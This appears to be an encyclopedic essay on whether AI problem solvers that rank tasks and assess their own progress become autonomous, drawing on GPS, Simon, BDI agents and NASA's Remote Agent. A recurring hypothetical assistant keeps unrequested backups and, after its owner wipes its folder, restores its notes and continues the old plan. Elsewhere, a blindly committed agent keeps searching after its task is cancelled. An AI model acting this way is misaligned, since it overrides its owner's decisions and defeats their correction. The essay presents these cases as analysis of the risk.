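# Whether an AI problem solver that ranks its tasks and checks its own progress becomes autonomous

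## The argument and what "autonomous" means in it

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. One argument in the field concerns general problem solvers, which can use the same methods on many kinds of problem. According to this argument, a capable one becomes an autonomous agent once it can weigh its tasks against each other, keep several going for a long time and judge its own progress. If that is right, developers could build an autonomous agent without intending to, because each of these abilities is an ordinary convenience.

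Suppose a small firm gives an AI assistant five jobs on the first of the month: moving the customer records to a new database, drafting a grant application due on the 28th, finding a cheaper packaging supplier, reporting on competitors every Friday and keeping the website running. On the ninth day the website slows down, and repairing it would use some of the computing budget for the grant draft. The assistant needs to be capable of task trade-off, which here means deciding how much of the draft to give up for a faster site. The five jobs are also long-running concurrent tasks, since all of them have been open for over a week, and the assistant records where each one stands so that it does not write to the same supplier twice. It decides, without being told, that searching trade catalogues for a supplier is not working, and starts writing to manufacturers directly. This is self-assessment,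 the system's own judgement of how far a task has got and whether to continue, change method or stop.

A system can have some of the three capabilities without the others. An operating system can divide processor time among dozens of programs for months, which is a crude way of trading off tasks, but it has no self-assessment because it doesn't measure whether any program is making progress. A present-day version of the five-job assistant would most likely be a language model with a scaffold around it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions and write code. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model memory, tools and a repeating loop of steps.

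The argument has four steps.

1. A problem solver with task trade-off, long-running concurrent tasks and self-assessment is more useful than one without them, so developers will add them. This is an empirical claim about demand and engineering.
2. Together the three capabilities make the system's behaviour consistent over time and across tasks. A trade-off needs some standard for comparing tasks, memory carries the standard from one day to the next, and self-assessment corrects the work when it drifts. This is mostly a conceptual claim, though only measurement can show how consistent a given system is.
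3. Consistent pursuit of a task brings unassigned subgoals, which are goals that nobody gave the system and that it adopts because they help with a task somebody did give it. The general link from ends to means is conceptual. Whether a particular system finds such means is empirical.
4. Some of these subgoals make the system hard to redirect. This is empirical, and it depends on which subgoals appear and on what controls people keep.

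The example makes the later steps easier to see. Suppose the firm clears the assistant's working folder every Sunday. All five jobs depend on the notes in that folder, so the assistant keeps a second copy elsewhere, though nobody asked it to. On the twentieth day, the owner is unhappy with how things are going and wipes the folder to start afresh. The next morning, the assistant restores its notes and carries on with the old plan. It could do all this without malice, and without even representing the owner as an obstacle.

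Step 1 leaves more to developers than its wording suggests. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision which developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a good deal if it runs unsupervised all day. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes the same split as a rule for organisations, with one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it may do, where the first informs the second but doesn't determine it. However, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has written on what goal-directed agency consists of, expects economic incentives to favour the training methods that produce the most agentic systems, because the broader the task, the more it helps if a system can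 work out for itself how to reach its goal. Both points can hold at once, since developers can build an assistant that asks before sending every email, but it would be nearly useless to a firm with five jobs to hand off.

Step 3 resembles the better-known thesis of instrumental convergence but assumes less. That thesis holds that agents with very different final goals, meaning goals pursued for their own sake rather than as a means, tend to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Stephen Omohundro's chess machine is the classic illustration. The five-job argument requires only that this assistant, with these jobs, finds some means that nobody listed. Showing that the assistant would be dangerous requires more. Ngo notes that convergent subgoals lead to dangerous power-seeking only in agents that have final goals large enough in scale to benefit from it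 and that pursue those goals even to extreme outcomes, and a grant application is not obviously such a goal.

### Three senses of the word

Whether the conclusion is trivial or alarming depends on what "autonomous" means in it.

In one sense, "autonomous" means operationally autonomous, or able to act on goals that others set for long periods without step-by-step instruction. In this sense the conclusion is nearly true by definition, because the premise already describes a system that runs five projects for a month, divides its effort among them and decides when to change method without such instruction.

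In another sense, a system is autonomous if it adopts subgoals nobody assigned, like making the spare copy of the notes. The claim that a problem solver becomes autonomous in this sense is substantive, and people dispute it because it depends on whether step 3 holds for real systems and how far they go in search of means.

The most demanding sense of autonomy is self-direction, the pursuit of final goals that nobody assigned. None of the four steps establishes it. A rough way to tell self-direction from an unassigned subgoal is to cancel all five jobs. If the assistant then stops guarding its notes, it was guarding them as a means to finish the jobs. If it continues, it may be self-directed, but a leftover background process that nobody switched off is a likelier explanation.

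Totschnig (2019), in *Fully autonomous AI*, contrasts the weakest and strongest of these senses. Engineers use "autonomy" for the capacity to pursue a fixed purpose without human guidance, while philosophers, following Kant, use it for the capacity to "give oneself the law". Totschnig argues that an AI that develops a general understanding of the world and of itself may well come to change its final goal, though he claims only that this is possible in principle. Most writers on long-term AI risk hold that an artificial agent cannot rationally change its final goal, because the change would be counterproductive by the standard of its current goal. Totschnig thinks this view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are.

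Even if he is right, his view does little to support the five-job argument, because in his account self-direction comes from general understanding, and ranking tasks and checking progress play no role. If the predominant view is right instead, the consistency in step 2 works against self-direction, since a system that holds steadily to its goals has an ongoing reason not to replace them.

### Whose goals? Definitions since 1991

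Published definitions of "autonomous" differ mostly over where a system's goals must come from. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) reviews about a dozen earlier definitions before giving its own. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. This excludes a payroll program, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and then waits for the next call. Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat meets their definition.

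Franklin and Graesser allow a system's "own agenda" to consist of goals that another agent designed into it, so "own" means little more than that the system contains the goals. On this definition the five-job assistant is autonomous, but so is the thermostat in the owner's office, so the definition is of little help in finding out whether the three capabilities add anything. In *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems*, Gomila and Müller (2012) also tie autonomy to a system's having its own goals, but they require the system to learn from experience and use what it learns flexibly to reach those goals. They treat how an artificial system could have its own goals as an unsolved research problem.

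The closest precursor of the argument is older than both. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) asked why people see autonomy in a dog but not in a chess computer that can beat nearly everyone. They answered that the chess computer has only one goal. It creates subgoals on the way, but it never has to choose between chess and something else. They argued that a system seems autonomous to the degree that it selects among several top-level goals, meaning goals that do not exist merely to serve another goal in the system. It must also last much longer than it takes to achieve one goal. And some of its goals should be "homeostatic", which means that the system never finishes with them and acts whenever conditions slip. Keeping a website running is homeostatic, as is making sure there are always clean dishes in the cupboard, whereas washing the dishes in the sink is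 a goal one can complete.

Covrigaru and Lindsay argued that an autonomous system does not have to invent its goals. Someone who chooses between television at home and a film at the cinema decides autonomously even if both options already existed. Acquiring goals is not enough for autonomy, since the UNIX operating system acquires one every time a user starts a process and hardly anyone would call it autonomous. Generating subgoals is not enough either, because every problem solver does it. By these criteria, task trade-off and long-running concurrent tasks are nearly enough for autonomy by themselves, while unassigned subgoals are irrelevant and self-direction is unnecessary.

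The assistant counts as autonomous, however, only if its five jobs are top-level goals. If it is instead described as having the single goal of doing what the owner asks, the five jobs become subgoals and the assistant is no more autonomous than a chess computer. This would not have troubled Covrigaru and Lindsay much, since they held that autonomy belongs to a description of a system and depends on the observer. But the choice of description matters a great deal to anyone who wants to predict what the assistant will do when the owner cancels a job.

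Recent definitions mostly measure how much people are involved, rather than where a system's goals come from. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses a sliding scale on which autonomy increases as users supply less input and developers write less of the code that controls the system. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. It treats the complexity of a system's goals as a separate property, so a system that does five jobs instead of one is not necessarily more autonomous. All of these definitions concern operational autonomy. The term is still ambiguous, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, repeats the claim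 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but nobody can check that claim without first choosing a sense of "autonomous".

### Traits of agency and "real" general intelligence

Ngo breaks goal-directed agency, which is closer to what worries people than operational autonomy is, into six traits. A system is self-aware if it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects it. It plans if it considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones, and it is consequentialist if it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes. It has scale if its choices are sensitive to effects far away and far in the future. It is coherent if its parts all work towards the one plan it judges best, and flexible if it adapts the plan as circumstances change. Each trait comes in degrees, and a system can have much of one and little of another.

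The three capabilities cover this list unevenly. Task trade-off is a form of consequentialism, and it requires some coherence, because a system that compared its tasks by a different standard each day would undo its own work. Long-running concurrent tasks require long plans, but they supply only part of scale, since a month-long job can still concern only one firm's packaging. Self-assessment is most of what flexibility needs. It falls short of self-awareness, because a system can estimate that a database transfer is 60 percent complete without any model of itself as something people might switch off. The capabilities therefore leave out most of self-awareness and the breadth of concern that scale also involves. Resistance to redirection can be accidental, as in the story of the notes, but deliberate resistance would seem to need at least the missing self-awareness.

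Ngo also doubts that agency simply emerges as systems get more intelligent. He sees it as a set of capabilities that training has to select for, though he grants that rich, open-ended training environments may do so. The content of the goals also matters, because a highly agentic AI whose goal was to stay subordinate to people might never seek influence.

Seth Herd, who studied how the brain performs complex cognition for more than two decades, discusses autonomy in the post *Real AGI*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and Herd reserves "real" AGI for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". He writes that full generality "almost requires" goal-directed autonomy, because a system that can think about anything must be able to gather new information. In his list, reflection corresponds to self-assessment,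 and learning includes the memory that long-running tasks depend on. He doesn't list task trade-off separately. By "autonomy" he means both acting without close direction and deriving new subgoals, and his joking example of a subgoal is "make sure nobody prevents me from working on my main goal". Because he uses one word for both operational autonomy and unassigned subgoals, a reader who accepts the first may accept the second without noticing.

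Commenters on the post mostly criticised its engineering. One objected that agency is more than sequence prediction with a few hacks, and that the connections between subsystems would have to be learned. Herd answered that a language model's general intelligence makes it much easier to connect to other parts. Neither was convinced in 2024 that language-model agents were useful for anything yet. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, ran shell commands and managed files on their own, but they lacked a self-model good enough for them to recognise reliably when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner.

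That finding bears on self-assessment because, on the scale that *Agents of Chaos* borrows, an agent at the next level up notices when a task is beyond its ability and hands control to a person. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, likewise count knowing when to ask a human for help among the prerequisites of generality, and they rate autonomy separately from both generality and performance. Better self-assessment could therefore make a system easier to redirect, a possibility missing from the argument, if the system stops and asks for help when it judges that it is doing poorly.

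Thórisson and Helgasson (2012), in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, come closest to listing the three capabilities outright. They compare systems by how each manages time, resources, learning and the improvement of its own learning. These headings cover long planning horizons and constant operation, the prioritisation of many simultaneously active goals, and methods of self-evaluation. Because they chose these features as indicators of autonomy, adding the capabilities to a system makes it more autonomous by their measure, whatever the system then does.

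To test the argument on an actual system, thought experiment or proposal, one has to ask four things.

1. Which of the three capabilities were present? A system with only one of them says little about what all three do together.
2. Where did the goals come from: a designer, a user, the system's own search for means, or nowhere anyone can identify?
3. What kind of autonomy appeared? Operational autonomy confirms almost nothing, because the definition already guarantees it.
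4. What else could explain the behaviour? An explicit instruction, a badly specified task or a plain software fault can each produce something that looks like a goal nobody assigned.

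## The General Problem Solver and Simon's plan for giving it several goals

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, is a computer program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed in 1957. It could evaluate its own progress, but it worked on one problem at a time and stopped once it had solved that problem. Its designers wanted to reproduce human thinking, so they compared its behaviour with that of college students who thought aloud while solving exercises in symbolic logic. Ten years later, Simon worked out how a similar system could serve several goals. He was trying to explain human behaviour, not proposing to build a more independent machine.

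### Means-ends analysis

In their paper in Computers and Automation (1959), Newell, Shaw and Simon describe problems in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, the objects are expressions and the operators are rules for rewriting them.

They called the program general because its problem-solving methods are separate from its knowledge of any subject. To use GPS for trigonometry, someone has to supply the objects, the operators and the differences that matter, but the methods stay the same. In practice, GPS covered few subjects. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents a version with only two complete subjects, symbolic logic and a puzzle about missionaries and cannibals.

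Every goal in GPS belongs to one of three types:

- transform object *a* into object *b*;
- reduce a difference between *a* and *b*;
- apply an operator to *a*.

Goals of one type lead to goals of another. To transform *a* into *b*, GPS compares them, picks the most important difference and sets up the goal of reducing it. To reduce a difference, it chooses an operator from a table showing which operators affect which differences, and sets up the goal of applying that operator. If the operator can't yet be applied to the object, GPS sets up the goal of transforming the object into one it can be applied to.

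Newell, Shaw and Simon called this means-ends analysis and illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is distance, and a car changes distance. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, so the parent has to telephone the shop to say that the car needs one.

GPS also checks its progress against a list of differences in order of difficulty, which its designers called "criteria of progress". In logic, the hardest difference is a variable missing from one expression, and the easiest is a difference in the order of the symbols. Any difference between whole expressions ranks as harder than a difference between their parts. Before GPS works on a goal of reducing a difference, it compares that difference with the one in an earlier goal and rejects the new goal unless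 its difference is easier. Newell explains that a subgoal should be less difficult than the goal above it because it is supposed to solve only part of the problem.

### The logic example

In the worked example in Computers and Automation, GPS must turn the expression "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". This is Goal 1, the only goal a person supplies. GPS compares the two expressions and finds a difference of position, since R is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. Goal 2 is to reduce that difference. The table lists a rule, R1, that swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or". Goal 3 is to apply R1, and Goal 4 is to bring the expression into the form R1 requires. It already has that form, so GPS produces "(if not P, then Q) and R".

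Goal 5 is to transform this new expression into the target. The right-hand sides now match, but on the left one expression has "if ... then" where the other has "or". Goal 6 is to reduce this difference, and the first operator GPS finds for it is R5, which rewrites "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)". Goal 7 is to apply R5, and Goal 8 is to bring the left-hand side into the form R5 requires. That form contains an "or", which the left-hand side lacks, so Goal 9 would be to change the connective. GPS rejects Goal 9 because the difference is no easier than the one in Goal 6. Without this test GPS could have looped, because it would have found R5 in the table for Goal 9 as well.

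GPS goes back to Goal 6 and finds another operator, R6, which rewrites "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". Goal 10 is to apply R6. Goal 11 is to check whether it fits, which it does with "not P" as A. The two negations cancel and the result is "(P or Q) and R". Goal 12 is to transform this into the target, and only the order of P and Q is still wrong. Goals 13 to 15 repeat the earlier steps with R1 on the left-hand side, which gives "(Q or P) and R". Goal 16 is to compare this with the target, and GPS finds no difference, which completes the proof.

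The example understates how much trial and error GPS went through. Newell, Shaw and Simon admit that, for lack of space, they showed mostly the correct path.

The 1963 version solves the same exercise with ten goals and rejects none of them, partly because it checks whether an operator suits an expression before it sets up a goal to apply it. It also assesses its own work in other ways. It stops work on a goal that exceeds a limit on effort or on the depth of the goal tree. For each goal, it records which methods it has not tried, which it may use again and which can yield nothing more. When an attempt fails, it can retry an earlier goal in case the result differs, or pick up an abandoned subgoal elsewhere in the tree.

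People supplied the rough standards behind these judgements. For trigonometry, the designers moved differences of connective higher up the list. Newell describes three ways of calculating how hard a difference is. Each came from experience with particular problems, and he thought none was appreciably better than the others.

GPS stops when it has solved its top goal. In the 1963 run, achieving Goal 10 completes Goal 7, then Goal 4 and then Goal 1, and the program ends. GPS measures only distances from goals in the tree, so it has nothing left to assess once the top goal is complete. A system can therefore judge its progress quite thoroughly without having any tendency to continue after it finishes.

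GPS supports part of step 3, the claim that pursuing a task brings unassigned subgoals. The program adopted Goals 2 to 16 itself because they helped, or looked as if they might help, with a goal that somebody had typed in. Because subgoals serve an assigned goal in this way, Covrigaru and Lindsay refused to count them as a sign of autonomy. GPS's subgoals are harmless because its operators act only on logical expressions. No entry in the table would let it copy its memory to another tape or keep a colleague away from the computer. The assistant with five jobs can copy files, so its subgoals can extend to its own notes. The two cases differ in what the operators can affect, and a better measure of progress would not have made GPS more dangerous.

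### Neisser's objection and Simon's reply

Ulric Neisser, a psychologist, argued in the journal *Science* in 1963 that programs like these misrepresent human thought. He wrote that human thinking contributes to a process of growth, begins in close association with emotions, and almost always serves "not one but a multiplicity of motives at the same time". He found none of these features in any existing or contemplated program.

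Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, quotes the objection and largely accepts it, agreeing that most existing programs appeared to have a single top-level goal. But he thinks the remedy is fairly simple, and he tries to show how a system like GPS could have emotions and many motives, leaving growth for another paper. He says his subject is human behaviour, not what computers can do. The paper presents a theory and doesn't report running a program with several needs, so it can show what such a design would involve but not how one behaved.

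Simon assumes that the brain can do only a few things at a time. The problem is then how to stop one goal from monopolising it, and part of the answer is that goals have to end. He lists four ways in which they can. A goal may end in achievement, as when a chess player finds checkmate. It may end in satisficing, which means accepting a result that is good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn. It may end in impatience, when a set amount of time has gone and the system takes the best option so far. Or it may end in discouragement, when the system has tried a certain set of methods and all of them have failed. All four apply easily to the assistant from the five-job example:

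| How the goal ends | What the system must judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Whether the goal is complete | All the customer records are in the new database |
| Satisficing | Whether the result is good enough | A supplier is 10 percent cheaper, though a cheaper one may exist |
| Impatience | How much time has gone | The 28th arrives and the best draft goes in |
| Discouragement | Whether the available methods have failed | The trade catalogues contain no suitable supplier |

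Simon points out that existing programs, including chess programs, already used mechanisms of this kind. In GPS, a completed proof is an achievement, the limit on effort is a form of impatience, and running out of methods is discouragement. All four require some self-assessment, though impatience needs little more than a clock. And all four make a system stop. Better self-assessment is usually an argument for longer operation, because a system that can correct itself needs less supervision, but in Simon's account its main job is to bring each activity to an end so that another can start. (Whether rules like these would restrain a much more powerful system is a separate matter, which comes up with Omohundro's chess machine.)

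Simon then describes how one processor can serve several goals. The simplest arrangement is a queue, in which a new goal waits until the current one has ended. This works if the goals together take up only a small fraction of the available time and each one joins the queue well before survival depends on it. A fixed timetable can replace the queue for needs that recur regularly, such as sleep.

A single goal can also have several criteria. In Simon's example, a hungry gentleman dresses for dinner and eats cooked beef that he has obtained legally, using a knife and fork. His goal could be described as dining in his dinner jacket just as well as satisfying his hunger. The chess programs of the time weighed the safety of their pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move before choosing a move. Simon thought that programs often seemed single-minded because their designers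 had given them oversimplified criteria, and that the basic mechanisms for serving several motives already existed.

This part of Simon's reply answers Neisser best. Neisser argued that people serve many motives at the same time, whereas a queue serves them one after another. A speaker who wants to inform and please an audience does both in the same sentence, so the speaker has to choose what to say by more than one criterion.

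The distinction also matters for the argument about autonomy. Neither a queue nor a fixed timetable involves task trade-off. Choosing a chess move by several criteria does, but within a single task. Simon's design therefore gives a system many goals with less task trade-off than one might expect.

### Two drives and two thresholds

A queue is too slow when something urgent happens, so Simon adds an interruption mechanism. Some part of the system must watch for urgent conditions almost continuously and be able to set the current activity aside, whether the system later resumes it or abandons it. The things that interrupt people include loud or unexpected events, bodily needs and anxious associations in memory. Simon connects this mechanism closely with emotion. EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning, had a rudimentary version of the mechanism and could break off its study of one syllable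 when the next appeared.

Hunger and thirst show how interruption works for bodily needs. Each drive rises with the time since the person last satisfied it, and it rises faster when the body stores less of what it needs. When a drive reaches its threshold, it interrupts whatever the person is doing. Simon gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Thirst rises by 12 points an hour and hunger by 4, and both have a threshold of 60, so thirst becomes urgent after 5 hours and hunger after 15. Drinking takes half an hour and finding food takes two hours, and each returns its drive to zero. The person starts at hour 0 with both drives at zero and spends the day writing letters.

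| Hour | Thirst | Hunger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 20 | Thirst interrupts the letters for half an hour |
| 10.5 | 60 | 42 | Thirst interrupts the letters again |
| 15 | 48 | 60 | Hunger interrupts the letters and the search for food begins |
| 16 | 60 | 64 | Thirst interrupts the search |
| 16.5 | 0 | 66 | The search resumes |
| 17.5 | 12 | 70 | The person finds food |

The thresholds have to suit the body and its surroundings. If the person collapses when hunger reaches 100, a threshold of 60 leaves a comfortable margin. A threshold of 95 would be fatal, because hunger would reach 100 before the two-hour search ended.

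At hour 16, both drives are at or above their thresholds, and the example assumes that thirst takes priority. But hunger is at 64 and still urgent, so by the same rule it could interrupt the drinking, and thirst could then interrupt the search for food again. If this continued, the person would get neither food nor water. Simon recognises something like this when he says that persistent, intense stimuli can keep interrupting the response to them and so prevent any organised behaviour. The thresholds determine when each need becomes urgent, but the system also has to compare needs that are urgent at the same time.

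### Where the goals come from

In Simon's account, an organism's needs supply its goals. A drive such as hunger evokes the goal of finding food, and the goal returns whenever the drive does. This is the main reason the letter writer's activity never ends while GPS's does. Covrigaru and Lindsay would probably call the letter writer autonomous, because the writer has several top-level goals, some of which are never finished for good. But the writer did not choose to get hungry, and none of the mechanisms for ending, queuing or interrupting goals created the hunger.

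Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, built on Simon's work and paid more attention to how motives arise. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) describes emotions as the product of interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. Its account includes "motive-generators", mechanisms that produce new motives when triggered, which can disturb processes that other motives have started. In a later online post, Sloman credits Simon with the key idea that an intelligent agent with limited resources and many changing sources of motivation needs mechanisms that happen to be able to produce emotional states. He adds that *feeling* emotions requires further mechanisms for self-monitoring. In his view, then, a system could have many sources of motivation, and even emotional states, before it had that kind of self-monitoring.

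In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) argue that people have several independent motivators, rather than one top-level goal from which all their behaviour follows. These motivators include comparators as well as generators. A motive comparator helps to select between motives, which is what the letter writer needed at hour 16. Beaudoin and Sloman proposed Sloman's nursemaid scenario as the domain for designing such an agent, and the project led to Luc Beaudoin's 1994 doctoral thesis.

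Suppose a robot nursemaid looks after six children and has a generator that produces the motive of moving a child to safety whenever one gets close to a ditch. When a child called Anna wanders towards the ditch, the robot acquires the goal of moving her. The robot's designer wrote the generator, and with it a standing instruction to want this kind of thing in this kind of situation. The goal might still seem to be a final one that nobody assigned, because nobody gave it to the robot at that moment and the robot need not have derived it from a more general goal of keeping children safe. But calling the robot self-directed would credit it with its designer's decision. The case for self-direction would be stronger if the robot had built the generator itself, from experience that no one had selected for the purpose.

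Ranking and monitoring cannot replace the generator. Suppose GPS received ten problems instead of one, with a time limit for each and a rule for switching between them. The ranking mechanism would order the goals already on the list or divide the time among them. The monitoring mechanism would check progress on one goal and decide whether to continue, try another method or give up. Neither would add a goal to the top of the list. Once GPS had solved or abandoned all ten problems, it would halt, as it does after one.

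This result depends on these designs cleanly separating the setting of goals from their management. Learning can make that separation less clear. In one of Simon's examples, a beginner on a bicycle keeps interrupting a conversation to attend to the road. With practice, the beginner acquires a program with a new goal, to carry on the conversation while keeping balance. The new goal only combines two old ones, so it is far from self-direction, but it shows that experience can change what a system pursues. A system that revised its own criteria through learning might go further. Simon left growth and development, the first item on Neisser's list, for another paper, and with it most of this question.

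A programming error could also make the 1963 version of GPS appear to direct itself. Newell explains that the program never erases a goal once it has created it, and moves old goals to auxiliary storage when space runs short. Each stored goal carries enough information for the program to take it up again at any time. This normally does no harm, because the program selects old subgoals only from the tree below the goal it is working on, and it quits when the top goal is complete. But if an error made it search the store after Goal 1 was complete, it could start working on Goal 9 again. An observer would then see a program pursuing a goal that no person had assigned and that no longer served any other goal.

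## NASA's Remote Agent: several tasks and self-diagnosis on a spacecraft

Simon's design for a system with several goals was not implemented. In May 1999, NASA gave a program with several goals, the Remote Agent, control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had built the program. It ran several activities at once, gave up goals that did not fit into the available time and diagnosed hardware faults, so it had at least a limited form of all three capabilities. Unlike GPS, which worked only on symbols, it could also control physical equipment.

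Controllers usually operate a spacecraft by sending it long sequences of timed commands, which a large team has checked against every known constraint. In the experiment described in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999), operators instead told the Remote Agent which goals to achieve in a given period. The software chose the commands, because the operators could not know the exact conditions on board.

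### From a goal to a command

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two goals from the operators for the flight: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The orbit goal reached the hardware in five steps.

1. A component called the mission manager stores the goals. It selects the ones for the next few days and passes them to the planner-scheduler.
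2. The planner-scheduler has a model of the spacecraft, which specifies that working out the orbit requires pictures of certain asteroids. It queries the navigation software to find out which ones.
3. The model also specifies that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it. If the spacecraft faces elsewhere, the planner-scheduler adds a turn.
4. The executive, which carries out plans, breaks the task of taking navigation pictures into commands for individual snapshots. It checks that the camera stays on throughout.
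5. The ordinary flight software receives the commands one at a time and operates the camera.

The planner-scheduler could not schedule pictures while the engine was thrusting, which required 2,416 watts and a steady heading. When there wasn't time to photograph every asteroid, it rejected the low-priority ones. If power was short, it might also have to turn off an instrument so that a more important system could run. The planner-scheduler was therefore trading tasks off against each other, but people had set the priorities, as they had set the order of differences in GPS.

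The executive ran the tasks in parallel. It treated a goal as a state to maintain for a certain time, so if a device that should have been on went off, the executive turned it on again. Covrigaru and Lindsay would call such a goal homeostatic. Tasks could interfere with each other. The swivel mounts of the engine and the solar panels shared an electronics board, and restarting the board to repair the engine's mount meant losing control of the panels for a while. Remote Agent therefore had to consider what else the spacecraft was doing before it made a repair.

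### A camera switch stuck on

The diagnostic component, Livingstone, received a copy of every command the executive sent to the hardware. It used a model of switches, valves and other parts to predict what the sensors should show next. If they showed something else, it searched for the most likely combination of working and broken parts that fitted the readings. It then used the same model to find the most efficient way to get back to the state the executive needed.

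The team tested this by feeding the software false readings. In the main test, the plan was to turn off the camera after it took navigation pictures, but the readings indicated that the switch was still on. Livingstone recommended further attempts, and the executive made them. When these also failed, Livingstone diagnosed the switch as permanently stuck. The executive then discarded the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan. The planner-scheduler produced one that left the camera on.

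A smaller fault did not require a new plan. When a thruster valve appeared to be stuck shut, Livingstone used the spacecraft's drift to narrow the fault to two valves, but it could not determine which one had failed. It recommended a different steering mode that would work in either case. Livingstone could also diagnose a faulty sensor instead of a faulty device. McHale's news article compares this to a warning light, which can indicate a problem with either the engine or the sensor.

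Two months before the flight, the Deep Space 1 project decided that the camera should stay on because of concerns about temperature. The team kept the stuck switch's false readings going for the whole run, rather than change the model, so that the software would never succeed in turning the camera off. The engineers redirected the Remote Agent by controlling its information about the switch, and it had no way to detect this.

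### Five days in May

The run began on Monday 17 May 1999, and confirmation reached the ground at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. The team soon became worried because the planner-scheduler was searching for a plan along a different path from the one in ground tests. The file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the file on the ground, so the software had correctly solved a slightly different problem. The simulated switch fault, the new plan and the navigation pictures all went smoothly, and the engine started.

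At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the engine failed to stop when it should have. The spacecraft was in no danger, and most of the Remote Agent seemed to be working properly, but the executive had stopped issuing commands. The team collected diagnostic data and then ended the run from the ground, at 4:10 p.m. according to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space*. By then the software had met about 70 percent of the experiment's objectives.

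A timing error kept the engine from turning off. Two threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side, shared a stretch of code that only one should have been able to enter at a time, but the programmers had left out the protection that would ensure this. If the wrong thread got there first, each waited for a signal from the other and neither continued. This had never happened in thousands of opportunities on the ground. Once the threads were stuck, the program stopped doing anything about the engine. Someone who knew only that an AI program was in charge and that the engine would not turn off might have wrongly suspected the program of keeping it on deliberately.

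The error also shows a gap in the Remote Agent's self-assessment. Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware but not the executive's threads. Livingstone therefore could not diagnose the deadlock, and people had to do it instead, finishing by Tuesday afternoon.

The team wrote a six-hour test for the remaining objectives and tried it out on the ground in about 10 hours. The project accepted the new test but refused to send up the code fix because it had not been tested enough. On Friday 21 May, other software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, and the Remote Agent correctly broke off the start-up. It completed the rest of the test, which brought the total to 100 percent. That figure counts the functions the software demonstrated, such as making a plan on board or recovering from a failure. It does not mean that everything worked the first time or that the Remote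 Agent could have run the mission for a year.

### Why an agent commits to a plan

The Remote Agent took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan. If it had made a new one after every picture, it would have spent nearly all its time planning. Designers of other control systems had already faced this problem, and belief-desire-intention design was one of their solutions. In this design, beliefs are the system's information about its surroundings, desires are its objectives or their priorities, and intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen.

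Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain the need for intentions with the example of an air-traffic system. The system might have to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while getting as many as possible onto the runway, and the wind can change while it is still calculating the sequence. Classical decision theory requires a fresh choice whenever the situation changes, which uses up time the system needs for acting. A conventional program runs to the end whatever happens, so it may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. An agent with limited time therefore has to keep its plan until it has a good enough reason to reconsider.

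What counts as a good enough reason can vary. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three kinds of commitment in formal logic. For an outcome φ, an agent with blind commitment satisfies

INTEND(inevitably, eventually φ) → inevitably [INTEND(inevitably, eventually φ) until BEL(φ)]

where INTEND and BEL stand for what the agent intends and believes, and "inevitably" means on every possible future path. In words, the agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded. The other two kinds of commitment add another way out after "until". The table applies all three to the assistant with five jobs, on the day the owner cancels the search for a cheaper packaging supplier.

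| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | After the owner cancels the search |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | It goes on searching |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | It goes on while a cheaper supplier still seems possible |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | It stops, if the cancellation removes the goal |

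Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can give up an intention only by believing that it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe this. That belief guarantees actual success only if we further assume that the agent's beliefs are true. A real system with such a rule would depend entirely on its self-assessment to end a job.

The Remote Agent was roughly single-minded within a plan, since it kept trying to turn off the camera until Livingstone inferred that it couldn't. It was open-minded about its goals, because controllers could edit them and the next plan would reflect the change. Step 2 of the argument is that the three capabilities make behaviour consistent, and both kinds of commitment do this. But only some forms of consistency make a system hard to redirect, and designers can choose which forms to build in.

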